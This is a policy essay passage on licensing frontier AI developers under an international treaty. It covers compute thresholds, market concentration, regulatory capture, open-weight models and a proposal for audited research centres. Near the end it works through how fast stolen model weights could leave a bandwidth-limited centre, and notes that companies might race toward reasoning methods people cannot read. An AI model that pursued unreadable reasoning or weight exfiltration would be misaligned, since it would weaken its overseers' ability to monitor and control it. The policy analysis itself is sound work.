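Company licenses would not ease the divide under the California proposal. Its list, which uses a spending threshold of $10 billion a year, includes only American and Chinese companies, so only two states would have a licensee.

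A threshold of 10^25 operations of training computation would put three states on the list of those with frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates that several American companies and Chinese companies such as ByteDance have trained models above that threshold. France qualifies because of Mistral's Large 2 model of 2024, which Epoch AI estimates took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. This estimate is uncertain because Mistral has not published the amount of training data. If the true figure is less than half the estimate, Large 2 does not put France on the list.

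Either threshold would produce a smaller group than the five nuclear-weapon states that have special status under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. All three countries above the computation threshold are among those five. Russia and the United Kingdom would be excluded, although Google DeepMind's London headquarters gives Britain a partial claim to inclusion.

A lower threshold changes this. A common rule of thumb for the computation in a training run is:

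operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the short pieces of text a model trains on. For a model that uses only some of its parameters at a time, only the active ones count. Three developers outside the United States, China and France have published figures that put a model above 10^24 operations, the example threshold in Trager and colleagues' plan:

| Model | Country | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
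|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | United Arab Emirates | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| Apertus 70B | Switzerland | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | South Korea | 32 billion | 14 trillion | 2.7 × 10^24 |

So at 10^24 at least six states would have a licensee. There would probably be a few more, but companies such as Canada's Cohere don't publish enough to check. Two of the three models in the table come from public institutions. An Abu Dhabi government institute trained Falcon, and two Swiss universities and a national computing center trained Apertus. A rule that licensed only private companies would leave the United Arab Emirates and Switzerland without a licensee.

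Increasing the number of states with licensees from three to six is a doubtful improvement, though. A company below the threshold needs no license, so lowering the threshold would give Switzerland a licensee only by making Swiss researchers ask permission for work they can now do freely. Training DeepSeek's V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, took about 3.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations, so its developer would need a license at a threshold of 10^24 but not at 10^25.

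A license test based on safety practices could also favor different countries from one based on financial size. METR found twelve companies with published policies for severe risks. Nine were American, and the others came from Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, none of which has nuclear weapons. None of the twelve came from China or France. However, a published policy is a very weak test, and Chinese companies could write one quickly if a license depended on it.

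### What an open rule can do that a fixed date cannot

The best reply to these counts is that they describe one moment. A short list of licensees at the start is no worse than the short list of airlines in 1920, if new companies can still qualify. A company that fails a licensing test this year can apply again next year, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff date excluded every later state from nuclear-weapon status.

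The nuclear treaty's drafters had a reason to close the class of recognized nuclear-weapon states, because an open one would have invited more countries to build a bomb and claim the same status. An AI treaty that based licenses on a company's size or capability would similarly encourage newcomers to race to become larger or more capable. A safety standard would be better because newcomers would qualify by being careful.

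#### How far away the threshold is

A lack of computing power alone does not keep most rich countries from training a model with 10^25 operations. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run training job might get 40 percent of that, so 10^25 operations would take about 7 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, a common rental price in 2025, the run would cost about $14 million. Jupiter, a public supercomputer in Germany with about 24,000 comparable chips, could finish it in about 12 days.

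Larger training runs would be harder but possible. The six smaller G7 members' combined 79,000 chips could perform 10^26 operations in about five weeks, and match the largest known training run, of about 5 × 10^26, in six months. In practice, the chips are spread across many data centers and have other users. Still, DeepSeek's V3, a strong model when it came out in late 2024, took only about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, so training one strong model does not require as much hardware as the United States has.

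Staying at the frontier costs much more than reaching a threshold once. A developer has to pay for experiments, failed runs and staff, then pay for them again within months. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will rise in cost from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the leading computer cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. They conclude that no middle power could keep up alone and propose that several build a joint developer.

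They argue that such a partnership could also draw on AI researchers. Of the 100 most-cited, 87 come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. This figure somewhat overstates the talent available to the middle powers, because it would count a Canadian who has spent fifteen years in California and has no plans to leave.

A company tier would suit a developer owned jointly by several states. Suppose Canada, Germany, Japan and South Korea owned one and trained its models in Norway. Under a treaty that ranked states, the parties would have to decide whose rank applied, and all five countries would probably have to pass before the developer could be certified. Under a company tier, a regulator could examine the developer itself and issue one license. For middle powers, this may be the most practical advantage of licensing companies.

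#### What would count as evidence of entry

New companies have reached the frontier in countries that had money, chips or a strong research base. Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI all started in 2023, and xAI trained the first model above 10^26 operations less than two years later. Two of the four are Chinese, one is American and one is French, so their success is very little evidence that a Kenyan or Brazilian company could do the same.

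The number of countries above a fixed threshold is also a misleading measure of the divide. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the United States was probably the only country with a model trained with more than 10^25 operations. China and France had apparently joined it by the end of 2024. More countries will follow as chips get cheaper, with or without a licensing system. By then, a license for 10^25 might cover work that no longer matters much.

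Better evidence that licensing eases the divide would be a license for a company whose home state had no licensee before, under a threshold that kept pace with the best models. The company would have to be independent. Germany's Aleph Alpha was once among Europe's main hopes for a homegrown developer, but Cohere bought it in 2026, so a license for that business would now add to Canada's count. A successful appeal by a rejected applicant from a small country would also help, as would a company qualifying without first getting money and chips from an existing licensee.

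If no company from a state without frontier AI won a license in the first ten years, governments could fairly say that the rule, though open in principle, shut out newcomers just as a fixed cutoff date would. One or two such licenses, even for companies from fairly rich countries such as South Korea or Canada, would show that the group could grow, which the nuclear treaty's privileged class never has. Persuading most of the Group of 77 would take a licensee from a country like Kenya or Brazil, and the present distribution of chips and money gives no reason to expect one soon.

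## Whether licenses would entrench a few AI companies

If companies from countries like Kenya or Brazil are unlikely to qualify for a license soon, licensing would mostly benefit the companies that already have frontier models. Critics fear it would create a protected oligopoly, in which those few companies hold most of the business and rivals struggle to enter the market.

Frontier AI could be an oligopoly for any of three reasons:

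- Training a frontier model costs more than most companies can raise.
- A license adds costs of its own, and a company that can't get one has to stay out.
- The leading companies might steer the licensing body or its rules to their own benefit, a problem that economists call regulatory capture.

The cost of training would keep most companies out even without licenses, so only the other two barriers count against licensing. The useful comparison is therefore between a market with licenses and the same market without them.

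Training costs already keep out many companies. In 2024 Belfield expected frontier training runs to soon cost billions of dollars, more than any startup, university or open-source group could raise. That forecast now looks a little too pessimistic. Moonshot AI, founded in 2023, released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, described it as almost equal to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, though many people suspected Moonshot had trained it partly on those companies' outputs. New companies can still get close to the frontier, so a license might exclude real competitors.

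### How a license could protect the leaders

The case that licensing would create an oligopoly has four steps:

1. Most compliance costs are fixed, so they weigh more heavily on small companies.
2. Incumbents, the companies already in the market, write the standard.
3. Rivals that fail the standard may not compete.
4. National competition authorities can't easily undo an international license.

Licenses could entrench a few companies even if everyone acts in good faith. Engineers who help write a safety standard will probably describe the methods their own company uses, so a newcomer with different but equally safe methods would find it harder to meet it.

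#### Illustration: one compliance cost, three developers

As a made-up example, suppose a license costs a company $20 million a year in audits, security staff and lawyers, whatever its size.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Compliance cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $20 billion | $20 million | 0.1% |
| Medium | $500 million | $20 million | 4% |
| Small | $100 million | $20 million | 20% |

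As a share of revenue, the cost is 200 times as large for the small developer as for the large one. In practice some costs would grow with the company, since a large developer has more models to test and more staff to vet. But even if the large developer paid ten times as much, it would spend only 1 percent of its revenue.

The usual reply is that a threshold would spare small companies. One of $500 million in revenue, like that in California's SB 53, would exempt the small developer in the table completely. Belfield adds that companies able to afford frontier training can generally afford oversight too, and that compliance would cost them a small fraction of what they spend on development. Only a few companies could do such training runs, and only once or twice a year.

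This reply works well for most startups, but less well for a company that has found a cheap way to train a strong model. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) puts the training cost of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at $340 million and that of DeepSeek's V3 at $5.4 million. The hypothetical $20 million would add 6 percent to the cost of GPT-4.5, but it is almost four times the cost of V3. A threshold low enough to cover V3 would therefore heavily burden a company like DeepSeek.

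Better training methods will probably force regulators to lower the threshold over time. Each reduction requires smaller companies to get licenses, and the fixed cost matters more for them. A threshold that protects small companies now may therefore not protect them in five years.

#### Refused companies and competition authorities

A license has an effect only if it keeps some companies out. Supporters would say that the excluded companies are the unsafe ones, and that the frontier already has few competitors. If a licensing body licensed each of the five to ten companies that Belfield expected rules to focus on, the number of competitors would not change at first. But this does little to show that a new company could get a license if it applied three years later.

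A company refused a license could still sell models below the threshold or build products on a licensed company's model. If it built on a licensed model, it would depend on a supplier that might also sell competing products. That supplier could charge it more or give its own products the newest model first.

A competition authority could deal with some of this. It could block a merger between two licensed developers or fine them for fixing prices, because a safety license wouldn't normally exempt them from competition law. But it couldn't license a company that the international body had refused, or lower the standard. A legislature can amend a national licensing law that turns out to protect incumbents, but a government needs other governments to agree before it can amend a treaty. International organizations are also often immune from lawsuits in national courts.

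Cargo shipping shows how long an internationally accepted arrangement can last. Shipping lines used to set prices together in groups called conferences. A 1974 UN convention accepted the practice, and the European Union exempted it from competition law between 1987 and October 2008.

### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each company's percentage share of the market and adds the results. A single company with the whole market scores 100 squared, or 10,000. Ten companies of equal size score 1,000, and five score 2,000. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, notes that US agencies now treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The threshold was 2,500 until 2023.

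By this measure, the frontier would score between 1,000 and 2,000 if Belfield's five to ten companies were all the same size. Real companies differ in size, which raises the index, so the frontier may well count as highly concentrated before anyone issues a license.

#### Illustration: the index before and after a refusal

In a hypothetical market, a new company called F has won 10 percent of sales from five older rivals. A treaty then takes effect, and the licensing body refuses F a license. F's customers move to the five rivals in proportion to each rival's size.

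| Company | Share before | Squared | Share after | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | 729 | 30% | 900 |
| B | 22.5% | 506.25 | 25% | 625 |
| C | 18% | 324 | 20% | 400 |
| D | 13.5% | 182.25 | 15% | 225 |
| E | 9% | 81 | 10% | 100 |
| F | 10% | 100 | 0% | 0 |
| **Index** | | **1,922.5** | | **2,250** |

The refusal raises the index by 327.5. For comparison, US agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800.

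If F had applied before it had any customers, the index would have been 2,250 both before and after the refusal. The market would have lost the same competitor, but the loss would not have appeared in the statistics. A steady index after a treaty takes effect would therefore be weak evidence that licensing had done no harm.

#### What current studies find

Estimates for AI models differ widely because researchers count different things. The lowest estimate comes from *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which counts business relationships among 1,204 organizations that work on models.

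| Study | What it counts | Period | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du | Shares of the market for using models | Early 2026 | 2,086 |
| Akimitsu | Use through the OpenRouter service | 20 July 2026 | 1,149 |
| Akimitsu | Frontier models, by developer | 2025 | About 490 |
| Akimitsu | Frontier models, by developer's country | January to July 2026 | 5,539 |
| *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* | Business relationships | Up to June 2026 | 360 |

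The top tenth of organizations accounted for about 85 percent of the relationships counted. This probably understates concentration considerably, since the count doesn't measure the size of each deal. The count's compilers expected shares of revenue to give a higher figure.

The OpenRouter figure probably understates it too. Software developers use OpenRouter to reach many companies' models and can switch between them easily. People who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly don't appear in its data. In July 2026 Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 percent of the use on OpenRouter, a share that is unlikely to be typical of the whole market.

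Du's figures are the most useful because they cover several years. The index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 percent, while DeepSeek's rose from nothing to 13 percent within 18 months. Du called the market moderately concentrated based on the old threshold of 2,500, but it is still highly concentrated under the current one. The four largest companies had 81 percent of the market.

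The illustration's method gives a rough estimate of how much refusing DeepSeek a license would have increased market concentration. If DeepSeek had 13 percent of the market in early 2026, and its customers had instead gone to its rivals in proportion to their size, the index would have been about 2,530 instead of 2,086. Customers would also have lost some very low prices. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in early 2025 at 55 cents per million input tokens, when OpenAI charged $15 for its comparable o1.

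Without licenses, this market was becoming less concentrated, largely because new companies entered it. This seems to be better evidence for the critics than the current level of concentration, because licensing could slow the trend.

On the other hand, the most concentrated parts of the industry got that way without any license for AI companies. Akimitsu's index is 8,100 for advanced chip packaging, where the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90 percent of the business. It is 10,000 for the machines that print the most advanced chips, because only the Dutch company ASML makes them. A licensing body could treat every developer fairly and still leave them all dependent on these two suppliers.

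### Evidence from Europe's data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union began to enforce on 25 May 2018, made handling personal data more expensive and legally riskier. It didn't require a license, so it is a fairly good example of how compliance costs alone can affect competition.

In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020) recorded which outside vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising, hosting and audience measurement, before and after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began. According to the published version, one week after enforcement began, websites were using 15 percent fewer vendors for visitors in the EU, with the average falling from about 14.4 per site to 12.4. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, and the concentration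 index for vendors rose by 17 percent. Vendors belonging to Google and Facebook gained market share.

The researchers suggest two explanations. Large vendors may have had more money to spend on compliance, or websites that had to drop a vendor may have kept the large ones because their products were better. Only the first explanation matches the argument about fixed costs. The second would still worry a small AI developer, because a bank choosing among licensed models might pick the best-known company for the same reason.

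Johnson and colleagues found that both changes had disappeared overall by the end of 2018, but persisted among advertising vendors, the group that regulators examined most closely. Perhaps small vendors learned to comply. But websites may also have relaxed when they saw little enforcement outside advertising, and this explanation better fits the lasting effect among advertising vendors. A licensing body for AI would watch a handful of companies very closely, so the result for advertising vendors is probably the better guide to its effects.

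The GDPR's effects could overstate or understate how much AI licenses would entrench large companies. Most of the GDPR's duties apply to small companies as well as large ones, whereas an AI license would apply only above a threshold. But the GDPR let any vendor that complied stay in business without an official's prior approval, which a license would require.

### Evidence from credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, began to use ratings from "nationally recognized" agencies in its rules on how much capital brokers need. The SEC had no published test for recognition. By the end of 2000 only three recognized agencies remained: Standard & Poor's, Moody's and Fitch. The SEC had recognized four others, but all four had disappeared through mergers.

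Congress opened the system with a 2006 law. An agency that meets the law's requirements can now register, unless the SEC finds that it lacks the money or management to do the work properly, or that it would have grounds to suspend the agency. This is close to the right to a license that a company tier would give. The three large agencies' share of all outstanding ratings has fallen slowly since then:

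| Date | Share of the three largest |
|---|---|
| 2007 | 98.8% |
| End of 2012 | 96.5% |
| End of 2023 | 94.15% |

The first and last figures come from an SEC staff report (2025), and the middle one from Carrier Management (2013). At the end of 2023, Standard & Poor's had 50 percent of all credit ratings, Moody's 32 percent and Fitch 12 percent, which gives a concentration index of about 3,670. Ten agencies had registered by the end of 2024, and no new agency applied that year.

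British figures are similar. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) calculates the index from registered agencies' revenue. It rose from 2,789 in 2023 to 2,843 in 2024, according to the FCA's *Credit Rating Agency UK market share report for 2024*.

The three agencies had other advantages besides official recognition. Many investment funds' guidelines require ratings from particular agencies, often the large three by name, and some bond indexes do the same. Investors also trust agencies with a long record. The SEC's staff list these as barriers to entry alongside the cost of regulation. There is no similar market without official recognition to compare with, so nobody can say how much each cause contributed.

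Newcomers have done much better in some parts of the business. Government bonds make up 77 percent of all ratings, and the large agencies issue almost all of those. Their share of all other ratings is about 79 percent. In 2023 two medium-sized agencies, DBRS and Kroll, rated 44 percent and 41 percent of new US mortgage-backed securities by value, while Moody's rated 7 percent. (These shares can overlap because several agencies can rate the same security.) Kroll entered the business in 2010 by buying a small agency that was already registered.

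Registration is also less restrictive than an AI license would be, because an unregistered agency may still publish ratings and build a reputation before it applies. An unlicensed AI developer couldn't train a frontier model to show that it could do so safely.

#### A small agency asks for more

Egan-Jones, a small American agency, has had trouble getting permission to expand. It wants to rate government debt and asset-backed securities again, after a ban more than a decade ago. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the SEC questioned whether the company had enough money and management to produce ratings with integrity. In August Egan-Jones responded to the SEC's decision and outlined its path to registration.

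The same week in March, the SEC refused to give Egan-Jones a temporary exemption from a rule against rating any client that provides 10 percent or more of an agency's annual revenue. According to Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026), the dispute began when a client asked for an unusually large number of ratings. The rule makes sense because an agency may hesitate to give its biggest customer a bad rating, but it restricts small agencies more than large ones. Standard & Poor's had revenue of $3.3 billion in 2023, so a client could pay it almost $330 million. An agency with revenue of $50 million would have to turn down a client worth $5 million.

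The SEC has some flexibility and once gave Kroll a temporary exemption from this rule. It may also have been right to doubt Egan-Jones, given the earlier ban. If an AI licensing body refused a small developer for lack of resources, outsiders would also find it hard to tell whether it was protecting the public or the incumbents.

### The dispute over the companies' own plans

The fear of regulatory capture became more specific in July 2026, because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had themselves proposed rules. Hassabis's plan for an industry-funded standards body attracted the most comment. Three days after he published it, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The SEC, which registers credit rating agencies, would supervise the new body.

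Satya Nadella of Microsoft, his head of AI Mustafa Suleyman, Jack Dorsey of Block and Aaron Levie of Box endorsed Hassabis's idea. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who both run competing AI companies, called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump who has generally opposed anything that looks like licensing, thought this plan had merit and preferred it to direct government regulation. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent", according to Axios.

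Support from competitors is weak evidence of whether the plan would entrench them, because leading developers might all welcome either a good safety rule or one that kept newcomers out. Dorsey's and Levie's support counts for a little more, because their companies mostly buy AI and would pay the higher prices in an oligopoly.

The critics disagreed with each other about what was wrong:

- Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, thought self-regulation would inevitably create conflicts of interest. Carmi Levy, an independent analyst, called the plan self-serving.
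- Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a clear path to compulsory ones, along with independent audits.
- Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, warned against locking in a system that benefits a few incumbents and their investors. He would give self-regulatory bodies a narrow role under public oversight.
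- Axios worried about startups and open-source developers, which would find a complicated certification process much harder than the leading companies would.

Some of these complaints are hard to satisfy together. Bengio's compulsory tests and audits would make the system safer, but they would also raise the fixed cost that worries startup advocates. Brookings called the companies' related offer "obviously self-serving", even though it advised the G7 to accept the offer on conditions.

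#### What FINRA's record shows about capture

Senator Elizabeth Warren has often accused FINRA, the brokerage regulator that Hassabis took as his model, of putting the firms that fund it ahead of investors. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply.

FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", but it didn't label any in the first year. Using public records of customer complaints and of brokers who had come from expelled firms, SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 brokerages that it thought should have had the label. SLCG isn't a neutral judge, because it advises on securities lawsuits, which often provide work for critics of brokerages, but zero still looks low.

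All of this is evidence that an industry-funded regulator can be too lenient, which is different from keeping competitors out. A standard that is lenient toward everyone makes it easier to enter a market, even if it does little for safety. To entrench a few companies, a regulator would have to be lenient with existing licensees and strict with applicants. The seabed mining rules did something similar by exempting the pioneer investors from an assessment that later companies had to pass.

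The board's makeup may matter less than critics expect. FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry representatives, yet Nguyen and colleagues describe a worry about "composition drift", in which public members' conflicts of interest gradually shift the board's priorities. Nguyen and colleagues also compare companies that pay for their own AI evaluations with the banks that paid for ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) makes the same comparison and thinks AI developers shouldn't write their own rules, though regulators will need their technical advice.

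The need for industry expertise is probably the most likely source of regulatory capture in AI. Much of the expertise in testing frontier models is inside the companies that make them, so a licensing body would have to recruit their staff or ask for their help. Even if it took no money from these companies, its idea of what counts as safe could still come mostly from them.

### What licensing would mean for open-weight developers

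Developers of open-weight models would find licensing especially difficult. They can't monitor or withdraw a model that people have downloaded, so a license that required either would force them to stop publishing weights, however carefully they had tested the model. Many also earn little from each model, so a fixed compliance cost would take a larger share of their revenue.

Any cloud company can offer an open-weight model, which limits what closed developers can charge for a similar one. If a licensing body rejected the best open-weight models, closed developers would lose some of their cheapest competition.

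On 24 July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other signatories published an open letter defending open weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't sign at first (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). The signatories warned against "premature restrictions" that would undermine competition and drive users to Chinese models (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). They also had commercial interests. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to companies that run open models.

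The split between open and closed developers soon became less clear. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta warning about dangers* reported that OpenAI had signed the letter. On 28 July, Anthropic opposed blanket bans on open-weight models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). By 3 August, more than 270 organizations had signed the letter, according to a Microsoft count in EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*. A developer can oppose a blanket ban and still support conditions that few open models could meet, so these statements don't show what the closed developers would want from a licensing standard. Hassabis did suggest giving the open-source community seats on the board of his standards body.

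In August, the American government's voluntary review of frontier models initially excluded open-weight models from US companies, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026). This would help American developers such as Meta and Nvidia, but a company tier couldn't contain a rule based on nationality.

An exemption for open-weight models from every country would mostly benefit Chinese companies at first. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* reports that people worldwide who want to download and adapt a model now usually choose a Chinese one. The paper proposes a legal safe harbor for open weights in the United States.

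Refusing to license open-weight models might not remove them from the market. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether anyone could implement a ban on them. If a government stopped only large cloud companies from offering unlicensed models, law-abiding businesses would have fewer suppliers, while people who ignored the rule could keep using their own copies.

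## Rules meant to keep the licensed group open

Exempting open-weight models would leave more of the frontier open, but regulators would lose control of the models that are hardest to recall. Treaty drafters could instead change the terms of the licenses, or what license holders owe to everyone else. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which presents proposals from the Washington think tank IFP, warns against any new regulatory apparatus likely to concentrate power in a few companies. The risk that a licensing body would do this depends a good deal on how many licenses it can issue and how long they last.

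### A fixed number of licenses or an open standard

A fixed number of licenses, say ten, would be the easiest to supervise. If Belfield is right that rules can focus on five to ten companies, a limit of ten would exclude hardly anyone at first. Inspectors would have few companies to learn about, and spies few to attack. But an eleventh company would have to buy a license or wait for a vacancy, however safe it was. New York City fixed the number of its taxi licenses in 1937, and by 2014 one sold for more than $1 million. Owners who have paid that much will fight any increase. Governments could auction AI licenses and share the money, but the richest developers would win them.

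Under an open standard, every company that passes gets a license. This helps newcomers and their customers, but each extra developer adds some danger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that outside assessors could enforce a maximum level of risk, and give "less than 1% existential risk per month" as an example. If each company could use that whole allowance, and one company's risk did not affect another's, the danger would add up quickly:

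| Licensed companies | Chance of catastrophe within a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11% |
| 10 | 70% |
| 30 | 97% |

The 1 percent figure is an illustration, and no sensible treaty would allow that much risk from each of ten companies. The licensing body would have to limit the total risk and divide that limit among the licensees. If their number rose from ten to thirty, each company's allowance would fall by about two-thirds. Newcomers would then face a much stricter test than the first ten companies, unless those companies had to pass it too.

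Lifland and his co-authors, who also worked on *Plan A*, think risk assessment would be the best system if regulators did it well. They warn that it is subjective and therefore less robust to a malicious or incompetent government. Their simpler option, designed for American companies, would make each developer use perhaps 70 percent of its computing to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that it publishes. An applicant can prove that it met a percentage, so officials would find it harder to refuse a rival of a favored company. But a startup training its first model has no customers, so it would need a temporary exemption from the 70 percent rule.

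### Permanent or expiring licenses

A permanent license would let the first companies keep a status they earned under an early, probably weaker standard. If licenses expired every two or three years, and renewal required the same test that new applicants took, an incumbent that lobbied for an impossibly strict standard would risk losing its own license. This seems to be the best protection against regulatory capture that a license's terms can provide, but it is only partial, since incumbents could still lobby for tests of whatever they already do well.

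According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the 40-year limit on a new reactor's license came from economic and antitrust concerns rather than from how long the technology lasts. Forty years would be far too long for an AI license, but if the term were very short, lenders might not finance a data center that would outlast its main user's license, and a developer might rush a training run to finish before its license expired.

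Expiry dates do little to keep the group open if renewal is nearly automatic, as it has been for the early investors in seabed mining. Drafters should also avoid a rule that companies lose a license they don't use. Airlines at crowded airports normally have to use 80 percent of their takeoff and landing slots to keep them, and in early 2020 some flew almost empty planes to do so. A similar rule for AI would encourage companies to train frontier models just to protect their licenses. Such a rule is also unnecessary under an open standard, because an idle licensee does not take anyone else's place.

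### What license holders could owe to others

#### Help with compliance costs

The licensing body could charge companies by revenue instead of making each one pay for its own compliance. In the earlier made-up example, three developers each had compliance costs of $20 million. A fee of 0.29 percent of revenue would raise the same $60 million:

| Developer | Annual revenue | Own compliance cost | Fee at 0.29% |
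|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $20 billion | $20 million | $58.3 million |
| Medium | $500 million | $20 million | $1.5 million |
| Small | $100 million | $20 million | $0.3 million |

A shared team of auditors and security staff, funded mostly by the large developer, helps small companies without lowering the safety standard. The US Food and Drug Administration offers more modest help by waiving a fee of more than $4 million for a small company's first new drug application. The main drawback of a shared team is weaker secrecy, since its members would see several competitors' methods. The large developer would also supply 97 percent of the budget, which would make it hard for the licensing body to revoke that developer's license. Governments would need to guarantee the budget for a few years if the license were revoked.

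#### Equal terms for foreign customers

A license could require its holder to offer foreign customers the same models, at the same prices and on the same dates, as customers at home. This would help a hospital in Ghana more than a Ghanaian AI developer. It would also give more people access to dangerous capabilities, so a company would need to be able to hold back a model like Anthropic's Mythos 5. The company could still choose the first users by published criteria that don't favor its own country.

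Equal terms would not cover models that a company keeps for its own staff. *Plan A*'s near-term policies include limiting the gap in ability between internal and public models.

The duty would also fail if the home state cut off exports. To protect nuclear fuel buyers from a similar problem, the IAEA has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan since 2019. A member state can buy from the reserve if it loses its usual supply, can't get fuel elsewhere and meets certain conditions. An AI treaty could keep a copy of each licensed model in a secure data center in a third country. The copy would give thieves another target, and the US government would have to approve the transfer of the weights before any dispute arose.

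#### Levies for states without a licensee

Companies already pay an international body for access to something they need. Under a 2011 World Health Organization (WHO) framework, companies that make flu vaccines, drugs and tests and use the WHO's laboratory network together contribute $28 million a year. Some vaccine makers have also signed contracts promising the WHO part of their output in a pandemic.

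An AI levy could be much larger. If licensees had combined revenue of $200 billion a year, a 1 percent levy would raise $2 billion. Divided equally among 150 states, this would give each about $13 million a year, roughly the cost of one training run of 10^25 operations at 2025 rental prices. That would help train inspectors or rent computing power, but it would not fund a frontier developer. Customers in the same states might pay some of the money back through higher prices. Governments that received a share of licensees' revenue would also have a reason to let licensees grow, even when there were safety reasons not to.

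#### Seats for states and civil society

*Plan A* would let most countries join only as observers with almost no vote. By contrast, the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria shares power with the countries it helps. Half of its twenty voting seats go to donor governments, companies and foundations, and half go to developing countries and civil society groups. A decision needs two-thirds of each half. If an AI licensing body copied these voting rules, states without a licensee could block a standard that favored incumbents.

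Board members should vote on the standard and hear appeals without seeing model weights or training methods, which would limit the loss of secrecy. The greater risk is deadlock. If licenses continued automatically during a deadlock, incumbents would benefit from the delay, but if licenses expired, a group of states could halt frontier work by refusing to agree. States that want a pause might like that, but the United States and China probably would not sign a treaty with that rule.

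### Plan A's answer: publish the research

*Plan A* would try to open the frontier to more companies by ending the leading companies' secrecy rather than by issuing more licenses. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, which describes the plan, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040, while "dozens of companies globally" catch up. Axios' *First look* (2026) also reported that one of the plan's methods is to spread power across more companies and countries.

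In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *Plan A*, called an AI monopoly or oligopoly "terrible". He expected other companies to catch up naturally if research slowed down and the leaders had to publish theirs.

*AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, explains how publication would work. Companies would still own their data centers, but they could train and experiment only in research centers that American and Chinese auditors monitored. Separate centers would run approved models for customers. Information in the research centers would go into three databases:

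- **A closed database** would hold model weights, some training data and some technical settings. Nobody could look at it directly, including the company's own researchers.
- **An internal database** would hold nearly everything else, including code, prompts and the models' written reasoning. Outsiders could request material from it.
- **A public database** would record everything that entered or left the research center.

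To protect the weights, the rules would limit total outgoing data to about one megabyte a second. Users would bid for this capacity, and the public would get a free copy of whatever the users took out. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter would fill two terabytes, which a thief using the whole connection could copy out in about 23 days. Stealing a model of that size over the network would take decades, as Astral Codex Ten describes, only if the thief got less than about 0.3 percent of the capacity. The auction and the public copies therefore matter at least as much as the speed limit.

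Anyone could also rent computing power in the research centers and run experiments on unfinished models. A Brazilian company could read how an American company trained its latest model, test some changes and then train its own. It would still lack the American company's weights and some of its data. The plan's guess is that about 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak, so the Brazilian company might have to work out the remaining third itself.

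The shared ceiling on capability would give it time to do so, especially once the two governments paused in the mid-2030s at about the level of top human experts. The ceiling might help countries with few chips more than publication would. Abecassis and colleagues expected middle powers to struggle to keep up with a moving frontier, and the ceiling would slow the frontier and eventually stop it for a while. However, most progress in the scenario is meant to come from more computing instead of better algorithms, which favors companies that already have the most chips.

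Publication would also weaken the incentive to race. Many researchers want models to keep reasoning in text that people can read, but each company has a reason to explore unreadable methods in case a rival does so first. If publication let every rival copy such a method immediately, a company would gain much less from developing it.

These rules have large drawbacks. *Plan A* predicts opposition from leading companies and much of the US executive branch. It also raises the concern that companies would avoid safety research that might embarrass them, because they could not hide the results. After months of informing the public about risks at AI companies, Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, welcomed a system in which outsiders could see almost everything a company's researchers see. But she called it a very tall order, since governments would have to force some of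 the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets. *Plan A* estimates a 5 to 20 percent chance that its proposal or something similar will happen.

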